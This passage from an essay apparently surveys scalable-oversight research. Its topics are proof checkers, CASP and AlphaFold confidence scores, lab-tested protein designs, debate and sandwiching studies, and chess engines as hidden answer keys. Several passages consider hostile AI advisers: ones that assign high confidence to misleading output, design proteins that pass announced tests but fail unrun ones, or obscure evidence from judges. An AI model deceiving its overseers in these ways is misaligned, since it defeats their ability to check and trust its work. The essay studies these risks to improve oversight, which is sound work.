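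Lean could not have checked that advice, because it combines mathematics with a forecast and a decision about risk. No one can tell yet whether the panel's answer was right. If a better attack appears in five years, it may still be unclear whether the panel made a mistake or gave the best advice possible at the time. An overseer of a superhuman system will often have to make this kind of judgement even when every proof is correct.

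### Blind tests for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids was one of biology's major unsolved problems. Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested how well programs do this. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have found but not yet published, or expect to find soon. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

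CASP's best-known measure, GDT, places the prediction over the laboratory structure and counts how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. It averages the percentages within four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

GDT = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) / 4

If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, the score is about 81. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with results from laboratory methods.

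This blind test is a good model for oversight research because no team can tune its answers to a structure it has never seen. It also reveals errors that experts could not find by thinking harder. A biologist can spot a prediction with atoms in impossible places, but usually cannot tell which of two plausible shapes is correct by looking at them.

Laboratories are slow to produce the experimental structures used to check predictions. To use X-rays, a laboratory has to produce the protein, purify it and crystallize it, and some proteins never form crystals. Electron microscopes don't require crystals, but they don't work equally well for every protein. AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predictions, while laboratories have published only a few hundred thousand structures, so nobody will check most of the predictions soon.

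The published structures also over-represent proteins that are easy to study or medically important. Some proteins change shape or have long stretches with no fixed shape, and a single laboratory structure records only part of this variation.

Laboratory structures can themselves be wrong. For one protein in the 2020 test, even the best prediction scored only 47. Researchers later reanalysed the laboratory data with AlphaFold's model as a guide, and found that a structure closer to AlphaFold's fitted the data better. The low score was therefore not entirely the program's error. But once a prediction has helped to correct the laboratory structure, that structure is no longer an independent check on the prediction. The same problem arises when people use one chess engine to evaluate another that has learned from similar positions.

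### What a confidence score covers

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT. The score predicts how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours will match those in a structure determined in the laboratory. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, while a score below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

The score covers only nearby distances, so it can be misleading about the whole protein. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold may predict each part correctly, with scores above 90, but put them at the wrong angle to each other. To check the angle, users have to consult a separate estimate of the relative positions of distant parts. A high score also doesn't rule out other shapes, and a drug designer may need one that AlphaFold didn't predict.

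Predictions with high confidence scores are sometimes wrong even about local details. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallography data in 2023 and found very substantial errors in about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions. An overseer could still use the scores to send the least certain predictions to the laboratory first, but testing only those would miss the errors in high-scoring predictions. The laboratory should also test a random selection of high-scoring predictions, especially for proteins unlike those whose structures are already known.

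The score also comes from AlphaFold itself. AlphaFold isn't designed to deceive, but a hostile system would give its misleading predictions high scores. A system's estimates can also be badly wrong without any deception, as KataGo's were during the ring attack.

### The laboratory as overseer

Laboratories have no existing structure to compare with an AI's new protein design, so they test whether the design works. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so that rate is not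 due to GPT-6.2 alone.

A chess adviser who was right 11% of the time would be useless to a weak player, who has to act on each suggestion before finding out whether it was good. A laboratory can test many designs and keep only those that work. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance may be lower. Still, the overseer's job is to choose the tests and pay for them, and nobody in the laboratory has to be able to judge a design by reading it.

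Choosing the tests is much like writing the formal statement of a theorem. A binding test does not show whether the protein also binds to other molecules in the body, provokes an immune reaction, or does anything useful after binding. A hostile designer could supply proteins that pass the announced test but would fail one that nobody thought to run. Miller and colleagues worried about this kind of search when they discussed hostile advisers in biology.

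### Hiding the checker

Lean could supply the ground truth for oversight experiments in mathematics, and laboratory measurements could supply it for protein structure, as Stockfish can in chess. People or weaker models would judge the AI's work without seeing the checker's answer. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment with research mathematicians and AI-written proofs. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, but they used school mathematics and a short time limit. For proteins, CASP has had a category since 2006 in which programs estimate the accuracy of other teams' predictions without access to the laboratory structure. These programs act as overseers, but nobody built them to withstand a predictor trying to fool them.

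One objection is that such experiments would test a skill nobody needs. If Lean can check a proof, a sensible overseer will use Lean, and hiding it creates a problem that does not exist outside the experiment. Fields with good checkers may also be unrepresentative. A research plan lacks the precise statement and finished proof that a theorem has. An AI trained against a proof checker has learned to produce correct proofs, so its errors may be quite different from those of an AI trained to please human judges.

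Every oversight experiment needs a hidden answer key, and for a system that is better than all human experts, a checker can supply one when the experts cannot. The checker can be hidden from the judges, just as the story was in Bowman's debates. The findings may not carry over to fields without a checker, and here failures may be more informative than successes. Mathematicians can, in principle, break an argument down until each step is obvious. If they still cannot tell a true theorem from a false one with the help of two debating AIs, debate is unlikely to do better on questions where nobody can make the steps so explicit. If they succeed, it may be because mathematics is unusually well suited to debate.

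The answer key would need some care, because a failed Lean check doesn't show that a theorem is false. The AI may just not have found a proof. Bastounis and colleagues also show that a successful check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. The experimenter could avoid both problems by using pairs of similar statements, one with a machine-checked proof and the other with a machine-checked disproof. Two AI advisers would argue about which statement is true, and mathematicians would decide. The statements could come from the Riemann proof. Rubinstein counted 1,484,729 definitions and results that its theorems depend on, and hardly anyone can have read most of the new ones. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing at two standard errors would take 100 judgements, or 100 hours of mathematicians' time if each judgement took an hour.

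A different experiment would avoid the objection that its task is artificial, because people already do this job. Mathematicians would receive a theorem in English and its Lean version, and decide whether the two mean the same thing. In half the cases, the experimenter would have planted an error, such as a missing condition or a slightly too narrow definition, and so would know the right answers. The definitions could range from two lines to several thousand, and in some cases an AI would write a persuasive defence of the Lean version. The mathematicians could use Lean freely, since the altered statements would also compile.

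## Why most oversight experiments use novices and experts

When researchers began testing ways to oversee language models, chess engines were already far stronger than any human player, but hardly any of the researchers used one. Most had novices or weaker models judge answers that could be checked independently, such as by a human expert, someone who had read the source text, or a program that ran the code.

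### From health advice to hidden stories

The pattern goes back at least to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), a blog post by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The post urged researchers to practise aligning models that might already do a task better than some group of people. Its main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3's training text contained so much about illness that it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", but in a much weaker sense than Stockfish is, since a doctor could have corrected GPT-3's advice.

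Cotra proposed sandwiching as a next step. For example, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers could. In the comments on her post, she agreed with a commenter that the experts should only grade the result, not help with the training. The commenter thought there was an 80% chance that a general solution would need major new ideas, because people have struggled with such gaps in expertise for centuries. The commenter's example was that a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law.

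In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran one of the first sandwiching experiments. Participants could question a language model while they answered factual exam questions, or questions about long stories that they had only five minutes to read. They did better than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and reached a less encouraging conclusion, discussed below.

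Debate researchers adopted the stories as their usual test. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these studies, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise. With a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, the novice is a judge who has not read it and the expert is anyone who has. Michael's team hired half of New York University's debate team for the experiment in which judges reached the 84% accuracy that Bowman reported. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the consultancy condition arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

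In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants got better at winning, though this was partly because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Michael's group then trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate. But when researchers at DeepMind tried debate on science and general-knowledge questions, with a weaker language model as judge and no hidden text, they did not get positive results.

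### Weaker judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on technologies that most of them knew little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Accuracy could start below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

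The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, in which case 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that debate corrects misconceptions, but it doesn't show that debate makes people reliable judges. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

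*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also had language models judge each other. A stronger model answered coding and logic problems, and a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer before a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

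The size of the gap seems to affect which method works best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method where two advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, it improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. An experimenter who tests only one gap could easily recommend the wrong method for a wider one.

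### Chess as a source of puzzles

Chess has been used in a related line of research, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supplies the training answers for a stronger one. OpenAI researchers included chess puzzles when they introduced this approach in 2023. However, the models in these experiments are language models and play far below the level of a chess engine.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the weaker model's internal activations, whether that model had solved a Lichess puzzle correctly. They then trained the stronger model only on the solutions this network scored highest. When the weaker model was the smallest Qwen model, about 95% of these solutions were correct.

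| Teacher and its own score | Student | Student's score after training on all kinds of teacher answers | After training on trusted answers | After training on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The Qwen student did better with trusted answers than with the official solutions. One reason is that the teacher sometimes found a stronger move than the official one, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues confirmed with Stockfish. They also trained a series of Qwen models, each on trusted answers from the one before, and the last solved 48.2%. But the OLMo student still did much worse than a student trained on correct solutions.

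These results do not show that a weak overseer can recognise good answers without help, because the network that measured trust had learned from puzzles with known solutions. There was also no superhuman system to oversee. Lichess uses Stockfish to generate its puzzles, so Stockfish could solve practically all of them. The best student, which had trained on correct solutions, solved only 54.5%.

Chess researchers rarely study oversight either. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing moves, but only ten with metacognition, which includes confidence, recognising errors and, in studies of people, relying on advice. The paper found metacognition especially underdeveloped for artificial players. Seven studies examined whether people and AI complement each other, none of which tested a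 language model on its own. The counts are approximate because no second person independently classified all the studies.

### The reasons researchers have given

Cotra considered Go but decided against it. She acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero probably made moves that top players could not recognise as good. But a program can learn Go from wins and losses, without anyone judging its moves. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries, which have no such simple signal.

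That is a good reason not to use Go to study training models with human feedback, but engines are still useful for testing overseers, because clear wins and losses make the overseers' judgements easier to mark. A commenter on Cotra's post argued that AlphaGo was narrowly superhuman but had no hidden knowledge to bring out, because its knowledge was limited to Go. Schut and colleagues' later work with grandmasters suggests that a program limited to a board game can still contain knowledge that experts want.

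A commenter on the first Deception Chess game also objected that advisers with enough time can play out the disputed position in front of the advisee, who then only has to see who wins. The commenter thought it unrealistic for the advisee to learn from how earlier suggestions had turned out, and suggested testing single moves that confuse weak players but that strong players agree on.

An experimenter can deal with this by limiting how many moves the advisers may play, and can vary the limit to learn how far ahead judges need to see to judge well. For example, judges might be right 55% of the time with no continuation, 65% after four moves and 90% after twenty. Seeing comparably far ahead in a research plan might take years.

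Playing out the position is also less decisive when there is only one adviser, who could choose weak moves for the other side. The judge could choose those moves instead, but might miss the refutation. If only one of thirty legal replies refutes the advice, a random choice has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. If the refutation takes two precise moves, the chance falls to 1 in 900. Zhang and colleagues designed a way of checking AI claims that depends on the chance of a random check finding an error. In their example, someone checks a conference schedule with *J* requirements by picking one at random, which has at least a 1 in *J* chance of exposing a conflict if there is one. A chess position can have an enormous number of continuations, far more than the forty requirements a schedule may have.

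Even written variations can be hard to follow, and Willis eventually told readers of *AI debate* that they would probably want to move the pieces on an analysis board. Asking about single moves is still sensible, but strong players do not have to agree on the answer. Requiring their agreement would bring back the gap between novices and experts, even though an engine could grade answers for positions on which grandmasters disagree.

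Cotra also expected work on large models to carry over to more capable systems better than work on small games. This concern is reasonable, because Stockfish has not learned to persuade people and does not behave differently when someone is testing it. Aphyer, one of the hostile advisers in *Deception Chess*, thought that social deception might be one of the last things at which AI becomes superhuman. But the DeepMind experiments showed that results from hidden stories have not carried over reliably to other language tasks.

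Michael explains that a method's success in bringing non-experts up to expert level is evidence that experts could use it to supervise a superhuman system. The novice-expert approach relies on this assumption, and chess could test it. An experimenter could run the same debate with judges rated 1200 and advisers rated 2000, and again with judges rated 2400 and engines rated 3200. A full-strength engine would grade both groups' judgements. If the two groups were equally accurate, the novices' results would have predicted the experts'. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 60% at two standard errors would take about 180 judgements from each group. The same rating gap may be harder to judge across at one level than at the other, so the experimenter should try several gaps.

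Another objection is that chess has no disputed values, since both players agree on what counts as a win, whereas people disagree about what makes a good law or a good life. But the questions about stories and surgery have agreed answers too, so this is no reason to prefer stories to chess. A commenter on Cotra's post made the same objection to sandwiching itself. If crowd workers mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support access to it, training a model to match the experts is not obviously progress. Michael makes the related point that debate may help people find out what is true, but it doesn't give a system information about what its users want when they have described it badly. Disputed values are therefore a reason to do other kinds of research as well.

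### Other likely reasons

Researchers do not seem to have discussed some practical obstacles in print. Debate and consultancy need advisers who can argue, which chess engines cannot do. Systems like QUEEN now partly solve this problem, and language models can write arguments based on an engine's analysis. Before such models existed, an experimenter would have needed strong players to write the arguments by hand, as Willis did.

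Strong players are scarce, and Zane struggled to find volunteers with suitable ratings and schedules for Deception Chess. But researchers need grandmasters only if they want to measure how much expertise helps. Any club player is far weaker than Stockfish, and the experimenter can use an engine to mark the answers. Many people play online and already have a rating that measures their skill at the task, while novices in law or surgery rarely have anything comparable.

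The main reason may be that most oversight researchers want to train language models. It makes sense for them to test methods on questions that people ask those models, and on which human feedback already plays a part. A chess experiment requires extra software and does not directly improve a product. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why chess almost never appears outside weak-to-strong research, where puzzles are a convenient source of questions with known answers.

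### What would close the gap?

A method that fails when any expert could catch the mistake is unlikely to work when nobody can. Experiments with novices are therefore a cheap way to rule out bad methods. Success is harder to interpret, because the overseers often lacked something that would be easy to supply:

| Experiment | What the overseer lacked | What could have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
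| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Knowledge of the subject | Study |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Time to read | A longer time limit |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Reading it |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about a technology | Looking them up |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability to solve the problem | A stronger model |

In the first four rows, the gap is at least partly one of information. A person who has read a story is not necessarily a better reader than one who has not. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the relevant passage, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence. In chess, the judge and the engine see the same board, and the engine is only better at working out what follows from the position. Chess therefore lets researchers study a gap in skill without a gap in information.

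Experts can also already explain what novices don't know. In one of Carro and colleagues' topics, people who believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed could learn otherwise from a single example of a commercial flight, which anyone can understand. Law and surgery are harder, but textbooks explain them, and language models have trained on many of these books. Textbooks don't explain AlphaZero's decision to move its queen away from a weakened king, and Schut and colleagues could describe the idea only roughly, even after extracting it from the network.

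Debate may work well on familiar subjects because the honest side can repeat an explanation that experts have refined over many years. If the debaters knew more than any human expert, the honest side would have to invent an explanation that the judge could follow. A good result with novices does not show that it could. Alex, the advisee who won the first Deception Chess game, doubted that his success would carry over to a larger gap in skill.

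### Answering what one knows

The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that some apparent oversight may not involve judging the model. They looked at 399 attempts to answer exam questions in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Participants who did not question the model did best, and those who answered correctly took an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly.

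Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The data do not prove this, because people may also ask more questions when a problem is hard. The pattern did not appear for the stories, where the strategy would have helped little because participants had not had time to read them in full.

A simple calculation shows why the strategy can look like oversight. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on every question, then

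team's accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

The team beats the model by *k*(1 − *m*). In this invented example, the person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% without help:

| Model's accuracy alone | Team's accuracy | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 79% | 14 points |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

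In the first row, the team does much better than either the person or the model alone, even though the person cannot tell good answers from bad ones on 60% of the questions. The gain would probably disappear faster in practice, because a better model is likely to learn widely known facts before obscure ones. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also argue that people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A grandmaster knows a great deal about chess, but very little of that knowledge would help correct Stockfish at full strength, so the strategy would mean accepting nearly every move.

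Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. In the first, a language model was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

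In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research, but these gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

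Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answers. Many debate studies avoid the problem by making the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time, so that blind acceptance scores only 50%. But this design does not test whether people can stay alert to rare mistakes by a system they have good reason to trust. With a chess engine, an experimenter can plant a bad move in half the positions or in one in a hundred, and still know which moves are bad.
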